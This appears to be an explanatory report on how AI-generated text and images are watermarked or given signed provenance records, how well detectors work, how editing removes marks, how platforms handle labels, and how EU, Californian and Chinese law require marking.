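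Outside testers need a developer's cooperation even to test a closed model's outputs. A warning would help most before release, when customers can't yet use the model, so the developer has to provide early access. To find out what the model could do if someone disabled its safeguards, testers need a version without them. They may also need to see the model's written reasoning. Testers need permission too. Wang and colleagues cite concerns that researchers who look for faults may face legal action unless a company promises not to pursue them. Half of the 16 White House signatories scored zero for encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

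Developers also often choose and pay their evaluators, and Wan and colleagues note doubts about these evaluators' independence. A regulator that chose the tester and could demand access would remove much of that difficulty. Such a regulator would matter most for models that companies use only internally, which outsiders can't buy or download.

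## How AI output is marked, and what survives editing, 2022 to 2026

A model card describes a whole model. To show where a single picture or paragraph came from, developers can hide a watermark in it or attach a signed record to its file. Either mark has to survive any changes made before the item reaches a viewer. Most of these changes are innocent, such as shortening a paragraph, cropping a picture or sending a picture through an app that compresses it.

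### Steering the choice of words

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today is", for example, "warm" might have an 80% chance and "cold" 20%. Both read naturally, so the software can choose between them in a way that leaves a trace.

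To do this, the developer keeps a secret key, a long random number. Before choosing each token, the software combines the key with the last few tokens to produce numbers that look random to anyone without the key, and it uses those numbers to favour some of the acceptable tokens. A detector with the same key can work out from the finished text which tokens the software would have favoured, then count how often they appear.

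The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then at OpenAI, publicly described a method of this kind in 2022. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, proposed one that is easier to follow the next year, based on a "green list". At each step, the key and the preceding text are used to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red tokens. The software then slightly raises the probability of every green token before it picks the next token.

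Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. People who don't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. If a passage has T tokens and G of them are green, the detector calculates

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

This *z-score* is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the number expected by chance. With 65 green tokens out of 100, it is (65 − 50) ÷ 5, or 3. Fewer than two in 1,000 unmarked passages of that length would contain so many green tokens. A developer who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can flag anything above about 2.33, but one who wants a rate of 0.1% needs a threshold of about 3.09 and will miss this passage. The table shows the effect of passage length when the share of green tokens stays at 65%.

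| Tokens | Green tokens | z-score | Flagged at a 1% false-positive rate | Flagged at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1.3 | No | No |
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |

A green-list watermark slightly changes what the model writes. Suppose the model would choose "warm" 80% of the time and "cold" 20% without the watermark, and the watermark multiplies a green token's odds by 7.4. If "warm" is green and "cold" is red, the chance of "warm" rises to 97%. If "cold" is green and "warm" is red, it falls to 35%. Across the two cases, the chance of "warm" averages 66%, so the chance of "cold" rises from 20% to an average of 34%.

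### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic based Claude's watermark on it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the software draws several candidate tokens and runs a tournament between them, using the key to decide which one wins.

The simplest tournament has two candidates and one round. The software draws both candidates using the model's own probabilities, uses the key to score each 0 or 1, and outputs the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. In the weather example, both candidates are "warm" in 64% of draws, so "warm" wins whatever the key. The candidates differ in 32% of draws, and across many keys each word wins half of those. "Warm" therefore appears 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, the same as without a watermark. The winners' scores still average more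 than 0.5, and the detector looks for this excess. SynthID-Text can run more rounds to strengthen the signal, and it has a setting that strengthens it further by no longer matching the model's probabilities exactly.

Researchers call a method *distortion-free* if it leaves those probabilities unchanged on average. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, compares such methods to replacing coin tosses with a secret sequence of heads and tails. Each toss is still heads half the time, but someone who knows the sequence can recognise it, because a fair coin would match 12 tosses in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts.

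The drawback is that a model with a fixed key tends to give similar answers when someone repeats a prompt. Mistral's method picks at random from a set of keys for each request. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how far the key can narrow the model's choice. Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, gave an example to the newspaper China Science Daily (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, some keys might raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and others lower it to 30%, but the software would still pick the word at random.

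#### Why predictable text carries little signal

After "The capital of France is", a good model has almost no choice of next word, so the key can have little effect. In the one-round tournament, the key matters only when the two candidates differ. If two words are equally likely, the candidates differ half the time, and the winners' scores average 0.625. If one word has a 99% chance, the candidates differ in only 2% of draws, and the average is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from unmarked text.

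A simple detector with a 1% false-positive rate would need about 87 tokens of the first kind, or about 55,000 of the second, to have an even chance of detecting the watermark. Real passages contain both kinds, and extra rounds increase the signal, but text made mostly of forced choices remains hard to mark. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives computer code as an example, since syntax often dictates what comes next.

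### How often detectors find the mark

Nobody outside Google or Anthropic can switch off the watermark in their products to measure its effect. Nemecek and colleagues therefore ran SynthID-Text's public code, in its distortion-free setting, on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times, once with the watermark, once without it but starting from the same random number, and once without it and starting from a different number. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary answers vary.

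The watermark had no measurable effect on the quality of the prose. When a language model compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which was which, it rated most pairs as ties, and the rest split almost evenly. The watermark changed *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the starting number changed it by 1.5% on Llama.

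They also gave the models 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. On Gemma, 61.8% of marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unmarked ones. On Llama, marking lowered the pass rate slightly, from 63.8% to 60.7%.

Detection was much less impressive. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found the mark in 39% of 200-token prose passages on both models. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 59% of passages on Gemma and 56% on Llama. On code, it did little better than chance. It scored a random marked program higher than a random unmarked one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the marked programs were identical to the unmarked versions, so no detector could have told those apart. Most were also short. Users who complained that watermarks would ruin their code were therefore largely mistaken, but the watermark was also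 a poor way to identify AI-written code.

OpenAI published much higher detection rates for textGrain in October 2026. At the same false-positive rate, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

These results don't show that textGrain is twice as good as SynthID-Text. OpenAI's figures are for psychology content, which can be phrased in many ways, and the company acknowledged that its rates were "substantially lower" for subjects that allow less freedom, such as mathematics. Nemecek and colleagues used a wider mix of questions and a basic detector that averages the tokens' scores. SynthID-Text's public code includes a trained detector that might have done better. A fair comparison would run both watermarks on the same model and prompts, at settings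 that reduce quality and variety by the same amount.

Mistral's test comes closer to this. The company compared several methods on 256-token answers, at settings that reduced variety equally and with a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its own method detected 91–95% of marked answers and beat both textGrain and SynthID-Text. OpenAI had reported, without figures, that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tried. Each company chose the conditions under which its own method did well, and as Nemecek and colleagues point out, the industry has no agreed test for comparing them.

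### What editing does to a text watermark

Editing quickly weakens a text watermark. 樊 reports OpenAI's results for 400-token passages, in which the detector found 92% of the unedited passages. Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut that to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

Part of the reason is that each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. Suppose the software combines its key with the two preceding tokens. Replacing one word then spoils its own score and those of the next two words, so a score survives only if all three words it depends on are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of words at random, 0.9³, or 73%, of the scores survive. At 25%, the figure is 0.75³, or 42%. Assuming that passages' total scores follow a bell curve, a detector that found 92% of unedited passages would find about 65% after the lighter edit and 23% after the heavier one. These results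 are close to OpenAI's measurements, though textGrain may use a different number of preceding tokens.

Length can make up for some of this. In the same example, a passage that keeps only 42% of its signal must be about 5.6 times as long to reach the same z-score. A lightly reworded book could therefore still show a clear mark when a reworded email doesn't.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied what share of the original marked tokens must, in theory, survive heavy editing for a watermark to be detectable at all. For a 10,000-token text in which the model's most likely token typically has an 84% probability, their basic formulas put that share at about 6% for textGrain and 2.5% for two older methods. The formulas ignore constant factors and describe what happens as texts become very long, so the direction of the difference matters more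 than the numbers. They also found that a scheme can preserve some of the model's randomness without needing a larger share of tokens to survive, so a better design might remove textGrain's disadvantage.

Anthropic says its watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. This agrees with published research on similar methods, but nobody outside the company can check how much editing it takes to remove the watermark from Claude's text, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the settings. OpenAI's results suggest that replacing even one word in ten with a synonym can affect detection in a passage of about 300 words. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

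### Signed records and image watermarks

A signed record can hold far more information than a text watermark can. A C2PA record can name the program that made a picture and list what other programs did to it afterwards. The generator puts a *hash* of the picture in the record and signs the record with its developer's private key. The hash is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone alters the file. A certificate confirms which company owns the key, much as a website's certificate does for HTTPS.

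If someone later edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, the program can add an entry describing the edit, calculate a new hash and sign the updated record. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way. The signer is usually the company that made the software or camera, so the record needn't identify the user. OpenAI says its verification tool doesn't identify who created a picture or why.

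A valid signature shows which company issued the record and that nobody has changed the picture since. It doesn't prove that the record is true, because a dishonest company could sign a false one, just as a fraudulent website can get a genuine certificate.

The record is usually stored in the picture file alongside the pixel data. When someone uploads a picture, the platform typically makes smaller copies that load quickly on phones, and the copying software may keep only the pixels. Some platforms also delete metadata on purpose, because it can reveal where a person took a photograph. A screenshot captures only what is on the screen, so it leaves out the record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing and changes of file format among the ways a record can disappear or stop being valid. These losses don't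 require new technology or bad intentions, so they usually count as non-adoption.

OpenAI also adds a SynthID watermark to the pixels. If an upload strips the record, the watermark can still show that the picture came from OpenAI, but the record's other details are lost.

A watermark can also lead back to the full record if it contains an identification number. The generator's developer stores a copy of the signed record in an online database under that number. When somebody finds the picture without its record, their software reads the number from the pixels and looks the record up. The hash in the record won't match if a platform has compressed the picture, so the software has to use the watermark or the picture's general appearance to link the picture to the record. This also requires more cooperation, because somebody has to keep the database running, and the viewer's software has to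 be able to read the watermark and find the right database.

Image watermarks have a good chance of surviving long enough for this to work. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, made everyday changes to five outputs in each of four media. They had a language model paraphrase and summarise the texts, compressed the images, changed the speed of the audio and video, and added noise to everything except the text.

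| Medium and watermark | Originals detected | Altered versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text (SynthID-Text) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Audio (Meta's AudioSeal) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images (Meta's PixelSeal) | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video (Meta's VideoSeal) | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

With so few outputs, the exact rates mean little, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too wide to be chance. But some of the changes were more severe than others. Summarising a passage replaces most of its words, while compressing a picture leaves every object where it was. Pictures still have an advantage, because a watermark can repeat faintly across millions of pixels without anyone noticing, while a short text has only a few hundred words.

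Signed metadata is less useful for text, because people often copy it from one file to another. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks for everything Claude writes, and signed metadata for files where the software supports it. The two can conflict if someone replaces every sentence in a marked document, because the watermark is gone but the metadata may still list an AI as the writer.

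### Why no watermark is impossible to remove

Better design can make watermarks harder to remove, but only up to a point. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a person can remove any watermark that preserves the output's quality if they can generate changed versions of the output and judge whether each is as good as the original.

The intuition is that most questions have very many equally good answers. A detector can treat only a small share of them as marked, or it would also flag answers that people wrote themselves. Most good answers are therefore unmarked, so someone who can recognise and produce good answers has many unmarked alternatives to a marked one.

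The result rules out a watermark that nobody can remove. It doesn't show that removal is always quick or easy, and its conditions don't hold for everyone. For example, a person who can't read Portuguese can't tell whether a reworded Portuguese contract still means the same thing. A tool that its maker said would remove Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

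Advances in AI make both conditions easier to meet. Rewording a ten-page report by hand takes hours and some skill, while a language model can do it in seconds and also check the result. This circumvention is good evidence for the claim. But language models could already paraphrase well when Google started marking Gemini's text in 2024, so text watermarks were weak from the beginning and never had a period of success for AI to end.

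Wide adoption would make this kind of circumvention harder. If someone asks Claude to reword a passage from ChatGPT, the new version may lose OpenAI's watermark but gain Anthropic's. As long as every capable model adds a watermark, a reader who can check for all of them may still be able to tell that an AI wrote the text. But if even one good model doesn't add a watermark, people can use it to reword the text and avoid detection.

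### Models that anyone can download

There are many such models, and a shared marking standard can't easily cover them. In green-list and tournament watermarking, the software that picks each token adds the watermark, and the model's parameters play no part. A company that runs its model on its own servers controls that software, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that adds no mark.

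Nemecek and colleagues could compare marked and unmarked answers from Gemma and Llama only because they could turn the watermark on and off. A developer could instead try to train the model itself to produce marked text, but a user who has the parameters can train them further and may weaken the mark without meaning to.

Image watermarks, too, appear only if the person running the generator adds them, however well they survive compression.

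Unmarked models that anyone could download were popular before the large companies began marking text, so they didn't break up an established system. The gap in marking exists mostly because these models' developers didn't add marks, and they couldn't have made users keep them. Capability affects how many people will switch to these models to avoid watermarks, because people give up less quality as the models write better.

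### Marks for people who aren't hiding anything

Defenders of watermarks reply that a mark can be useful without stopping a determined forger, because most people who pass on AI output don't try to disguise it. Li told 樊 that textGrain is now mainly useful against people who copy and paste AI text unchanged, and that it doesn't work well against careful rewriting.

Suppose 100 people hand in 300-word reports written by ChatGPT, and 80 of them change nothing. At OpenAI's best rate, a detector would find the mark in about 76 of those 80, even if it missed the 20 edited ones. A school or a publisher might find that worthwhile. So might a company filtering AI text out of its training data, since it needs to remove most of that text but not all of it.

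This reply is more convincing for pictures than for text. Many people forward pictures without editing them, and image watermarks can often survive the changes that apps make along the way. But light editing is part of the ordinary use of text, because people swap words to sound more like themselves. A typical product review or social media post is also well under 150 words, and at roughly that length OpenAI's detector missed one unedited passage in five.

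A detected watermark also doesn't show how much the model contributed. If someone writes an essay and asks ChatGPT to correct two sentences, the corrected text can carry the watermark, and the detector finds the same kind of signal as it would if the model had supplied the ideas. A missing watermark shows even less, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected.

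The usefulness of marks in ordinary cases also depends on who can check for them. OpenAI lets anyone check pictures and audio, but only researchers and organisations it has approved can use its text detector. It says this is because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. Li adds that people could use an unrestricted detector to check whether their edits had removed the mark. Some methods let the public check for a watermark without being able to forge one, but people could still use them to test their edits.

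If the purpose is to catch people who paste text unchanged, though, restricting the detector works against that purpose, because it prevents teachers and editors from checking the unaltered text that the detector could identify. The restriction does make evasion harder, but the watermark was unlikely to catch evaders anyway. The risk of false accusations is a better reason for caution, since even a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 of every 1,000 human-written essays.

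## Who marks AI output and who shows the label: from promises to legal duty, 2023 to 2026

Even an image watermark that survives compression helps Instagram users only if Instagram checks for it and shows them the result. AI companies began promising to mark their output in 2023, and in 2024 several large platforms promised to tell users about the marks. China made much of this compulsory in September 2025, and the EU and California followed with narrower requirements in August 2026.

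### Four steps from generator to viewer

A viewer sees a label only if four steps in a row succeed. Suppose that generators mark 60% of AI-made pictures, 70% of those marks reach a platform intact, platforms read 60% of the marks that arrive, and half of the resulting labels appear where people look. The share of AI-made pictures with a label that viewers notice is then

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.126

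or about 13%, although each step works at least half the time. If every generator began marking every picture, the share would rise only to 21%. To reach 90%, each of the four steps would have to work about 97% of the time.

These numbers are invented, and published audits don't supply real ones. Each figure in the example is a share of the pictures that got through the previous step. An audit that posts AI-made pictures and counts the labels measures several steps at once, so multiplying its result by the share of generators that add marks would count missing marks twice. Also, one study counts generators while another counts posts, and a few popular generators probably make most of the pictures people see.

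The steps can also depend on each other. Suppose half of all AI-made pictures come from companies that mark everything and go to platforms that read every mark, while the other half are neither marked nor checked for marks. Each step works for half the pictures, and half end up with a label, whereas multiplying the two rates would give a quarter.

### Which generators added marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators before the EU's marking duty applied. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at a McDonald's. They searched the files for metadata, C2PA records and known watermarks, and looked for visible labels.

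They found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 systems (38%) and counted all 19 as having adequate watermarking. That is generous, because five of them marked only some of their pictures and another six relied on ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can easily remove. Only the other eight (16% of all systems) marked every test picture with something stronger.

The study gives the share of systems that visibly label deepfakes as 8% in its summary and 18% in its results. The lower figure counts only the four systems that labelled every picture, while the higher one includes five more that did so only in their free version or if the user chose to. The lower figure is the better guide to what viewers would see, because a user who wants to deceive people will turn an optional label off.

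| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark on at least some pictures | Visible label on every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Apps and websites connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Models and apps hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Apps and websites that don't say whose model they use | 15 | 3 | 1 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies had their own reasons to add hidden marks, since many of them also run platforms or train models and want to keep AI-made pictures from polluting either. Small apps don't get this benefit, and their customers often want pictures that don't look AI-made. Some apps made money from visible labels by putting them on free pictures and removing them for paying customers.

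Marks also tended to disappear when one company built on another's model. Most of the apps that named their model used one from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. Both developers supplied watermarking software, but many of those apps produced pictures with no detectable watermark. The developers could have built a watermark into the model itself, so that pictures would carry it unless an app maker removed it.

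The study may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret. It also gave ChatGPT the same weight as an obscure phone app. Since ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their pictures, the share of AI-made pictures that carried a mark could have been well above 38%.

### What platforms did with the marks

In October 2025 reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that the file contained a C2PA record saying that AI had made it. They then uploaded it to eight social platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI, and they had to click to open the video's description to see it.

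A test of one video cannot establish a failure rate, but eight removals out of eight are unlikely to be chance. Not every platform had broken a promise, since Meta and Pinterest had promised to label AI-made images but not video. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would label video. Google, Meta and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, all sat on C2PA's steering committee. ICRA's member companies had been just as slow to label their own websites.

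Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger audit that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own generator.

Google and Meta regularly failed to label output from their own generators. Each controlled both the generator and the platform, so those failures can't be explained by the difficulty of getting independent companies to cooperate. Hany Farid, who studies digital forgeries at the University of California, Berkeley, told Indicator that disclosure didn't seem to be the platforms' highest priority. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, said many platforms read the records but sometimes used them only internally.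 In those cases the first three steps had worked, but viewers still saw no label.

By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

Incompatible formats explain much of the pattern. According to IPTC, OpenAI and Google put their statements in C2PA records, while Meta used a field in a picture's ordinary metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the ordinary field, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both, but its software couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used, so it recognised OpenAI's and Meta's output and missed Google's. Each platform therefore recognised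 output from two of the three companies, which presumably explains both 67% figures.

Instagram apparently read only the ordinary field, which should at least have let it recognise Meta's images. If a third of the 105 images came from Meta, and all 15 labels were on those, Instagram still failed to label more than half of Meta's images.

IPTC recommends that generators use both formats, which would take little effort and wouldn't require the platforms to agree on one format. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, thinks the platforms have the engineers to support C2PA immediately and lack only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the results showed voluntary commitments by these companies "cannot be taken seriously".

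The audits tested the easiest case, because the generators' makers had promised to cooperate and nobody tried to remove a mark. The failures came from non-adoption, including by companies that had adopted incompatible versions of the same idea. Better AI didn't defeat these labels or make them unnecessary.

### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between companies that provide generators and organisations that use them professionally. Providers must ensure that output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Professional users must tell people when content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless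 a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

The duty to mark is therefore much broader than the duty to show a label. A company can publish AI-written advertising without telling readers, although the generator has to mark the text. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". Because only software can read the mark, a person who is sent a marked picture in a group chat can't tell from the mark that AI made it.

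About 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code by the end of July 2026. Of the 266 that had signed by 18 November, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Black Forest Labs, whose models are used in many apps. Adobe, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI aren't on the European Commission's list, though they may still comply in other ways, as Adobe's early use of C2PA shows. The signatories also include the airline Lufthansa, so their number is a poor guide to how much of the world's AI output the code covers.

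Signing the code brings a private benefit, a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026), regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The European Commission's *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) adds that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code. The code leaves out much everyday writing. Search Engine Journal notes that it doesn't require watermarks in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

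California's duty to mark AI output began on 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. It covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must embed hidden marks in pictures, sound and video, and give the public a free tool for detecting them. The 2024 law set a penalty of $5,000 for each violation and counts each day as a new violation.

China's measures had been in force since 1 September 2025 and cover more of the chain. Companies that offer AI generators must put visible labels on content such as synthetic voices and realistic pictures, and must record their name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms must check that metadata. A company may give users output without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but it must keep a record of who they are for at least six months. The measures also forbid people to delete or forge labels maliciously.

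| Step | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator adds a hidden mark | Required since August 2026; since 2 December for older systems | Required since August 2026, but not for text | Required since September 2025 |
| Platform reads the mark | Encouraged for signatories | Required from January 2027 | Required |
| Audience sees a label | Professional users must label deepfakes and some text | Platforms must show origin information from January 2027 | Generators and platforms must show labels |

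China's rules come closest to covering the whole chain, but they only state what companies must do. An audit like Indicator's would be needed to measure how often Chinese viewers see a correct label.

#### Thirteen companies and six detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked whether 13 providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok, had built the detectors that the new laws called for. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

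Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the six with detectors, only one company's tool correctly identified every image from that company's own generator. That is much easier than recognising AI-made pictures in general, since each company had designed both the mark and the detector.

The census took place soon after the duties began, so some companies may still have been working to comply. The EU had also given systems already on its market until December. California gave them no extra time, so the case that the seven were in breach is stronger under its law. Still, some companies committed to marking their output only after the two laws took effect, which suggests that legal pressure had started to bring about marking that years of promises hadn't.

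On the day the EU's grace period ended, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large companies were still struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, who had worked on watermarks at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detectors. The duty has covered older systems only since 2 December, so it is too early to tell how regulators will use their power to fine.

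### Claude's marks and ChatGPT's

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU's code, but they applied their text watermarks very differently.

| | Claude | ChatGPT and OpenAI's other models |
|---|---|---|
| Where ordinary users' text gets a watermark | Worldwide | In the EU |
| Text from other companies' apps built on the model | Watermarked automatically | Watermarked only if the app's maker turns it on |
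| Who can check text | Approved organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Who can check files | Anyone | Anyone, for pictures and sound |

Anthropic's policy covers Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026. The company has since extended it to many older models, though some of these may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Euronews' *EU compliance, delivered globally* (2026) stressed that the marking applied wherever the user was.

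OpenAI announced its own plan on 5 October. Rijo reports that the company wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback" before going further than the EU. OpenAI also plans to open-source its watermarking technology.

OpenAI's policy depends on where the user is, so a press release written with ChatGPT in New York has no watermark by default, even if most of its readers are in Paris. The opt-in for app makers leaves another gap. Each of them has to decide whether to add a mark that mainly benefits other people, and one whose customers dislike watermarks has good reason not to. Anthropic makes that decision for every app built on Claude, so it has become a gatekeeper for those apps, much as the makers of website software did for page markup.

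#### Angry customers

Many Claude users objected. In August 2026 Mike Masnick, a writer at Techdirt, linked to a Business Insider report that some were cancelling their subscriptions. A TechRadar headline, *'I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'*, quoted one person's prediction. Neither article shows how many people left. Google had been marking Gemini's text in a similar way, apparently without the same anger, so the objectors may have been reacting partly to Anthropic's announcement.

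One complaint was that the watermark would make Claude write worse. Uuk reports that experts rejected this, and Nemecek and colleagues' measurements on other models support the experts, at least for prose. Another complaint was that users could not opt out. An opt-out would satisfy people with innocent reasons for avoiding the mark, but everyone who wanted to pass off AI text as their own would use it too.

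The backlash matters even if few people cancelled, because it gives companies a reason not to mark text before their rivals do. If 2% of customers left the only chatbot with a watermark, its maker would bear that loss alone, while teachers and publishers would get most of the benefit. If every good chatbot had a watermark, those customers would have little reason to switch. The EU's law removes much of this disadvantage within Europe, but an American who dislikes Claude's watermark can still switch to ChatGPT.

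### Marks that mislead or expose people

Even an accurate detector can mislead people about who wrote a text. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that Claude marks text it has only proofread, although the Act exempts standard editing and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Meanwhile, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it.

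Anthropic says on its help page that a detected mark means Claude may have processed the text, but that the ideas and words may have come from somebody else.

This answers the charge that Anthropic is misleading people, but it doesn't remove the risk. Educational organisations can apply to use the detector. A student who writes an essay in a second language and asks Claude to correct the grammar could hand in text with a strong watermark, and a teacher who hasn't read the help page may take the watermark as proof of cheating. Masnick argues that marking most burdens people who use the tools properly. People who set out to deceive have more reason to remove the mark.

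Readers also seem to trust content less when it carries such a label. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi's *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024) found that the label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, but it applied even to true headlines, including ones people had written, so a mistaken label does harm even when nobody accuses the writer of anything.

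Another objection is that provenance records could expose anonymous sources. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a documentary filmmaker who captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The filmmaker hasn't used AI, but a C2PA record on the footage may list the camera model and editing software. That could be enough to identify someone in a small company.

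AI companies reply that their marks contain no personal information. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude's text watermark doesn't encode the customer's identity, the prompt or details of the conversation. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* says something similar about the records attached to files, and the checking tool examines a file without uploading it. OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found a watermark.

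These replies address the privacy of people who use chatbots, but the filmmaker's problem comes from a camera and an editing program. The filmmaker's simplest protection is to delete the record before sending the file. A deceiver can do the same to an AI-made video, so a platform that allows deletion also protects deceivers, while one that treats files without records as suspect also penalises the filmmaker. A law can also require records of users' identities, whatever the marks themselves contain, as China's does for users who ask for unlabelled output.

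### What a label does to everything without one

The state senator behind California's law had warned that labelling some content makes the rest look authentic. The best-known experiments on this problem concern fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed Americans true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. When no headline had a warning, participants were willing to share about 30% of the false ones. When some of the false headlines had warnings, participants were willing to share 16% of those and 36% of the false headlines without warnings.

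People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, a missing mark no longer implied a check, and participants were willing to share only 27% of the unmarked false headlines.

The experiment supports the senator's concern, but its numbers may not apply to AI labels. Its warnings marked a story's truth as disputed, whereas an AI label shows only how a picture was made, and many AI-made pictures deceive nobody. The result for verified headlines is more useful to designers, because it suggests that platforms could reduce the false confidence that partial AI labelling creates by displaying signed records from cameras.

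Some extra confidence in unlabelled pictures is also reasonable. Suppose half of the pictures on a platform are AI-made. If the platform labels 67% of the AI-made pictures, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in Indicator's test, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls from 50% to about 25%. At Instagram's rate of 14%, it falls only to 46%. Viewers would be wrong to treat either chance as zero, especially on Instagram, where a missing label was nearly worthless as evidence. Even the 25% figure is too low for a picture that somebody has a motive to fake.

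Labels can still be useful to the people who see them. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage, whose work the Post cites, found that labelling AI content informed people that it was fake. But Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist quoted by IPTC, warned that inconsistent and incomplete labelling may have unexpected effects on trust online.

### Platforms start to penalise missing labels

On 2 December 2026 Meta gave people who post on Instagram and Facebook a stronger reason to label AI content themselves. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the company now requires labels on realistic AI-made images, video and sound. If Meta detects an unlabelled item, it will show it to fewer people until the creator adds a label or successfully asks for a review. It will also stop recommending accounts that repeatedly leave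 labels off. Pictures with only minimal edits don't need a label, which avoids some of the trouble over proofread text.

The policy gives creators who depend on reaching an audience a reason to label honestly, whatever other creators do. But it works only to the extent that Meta can find undeclared AI content. X faces the same problem. It is also testing automatic detection and tagging of AI-made posts, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*.

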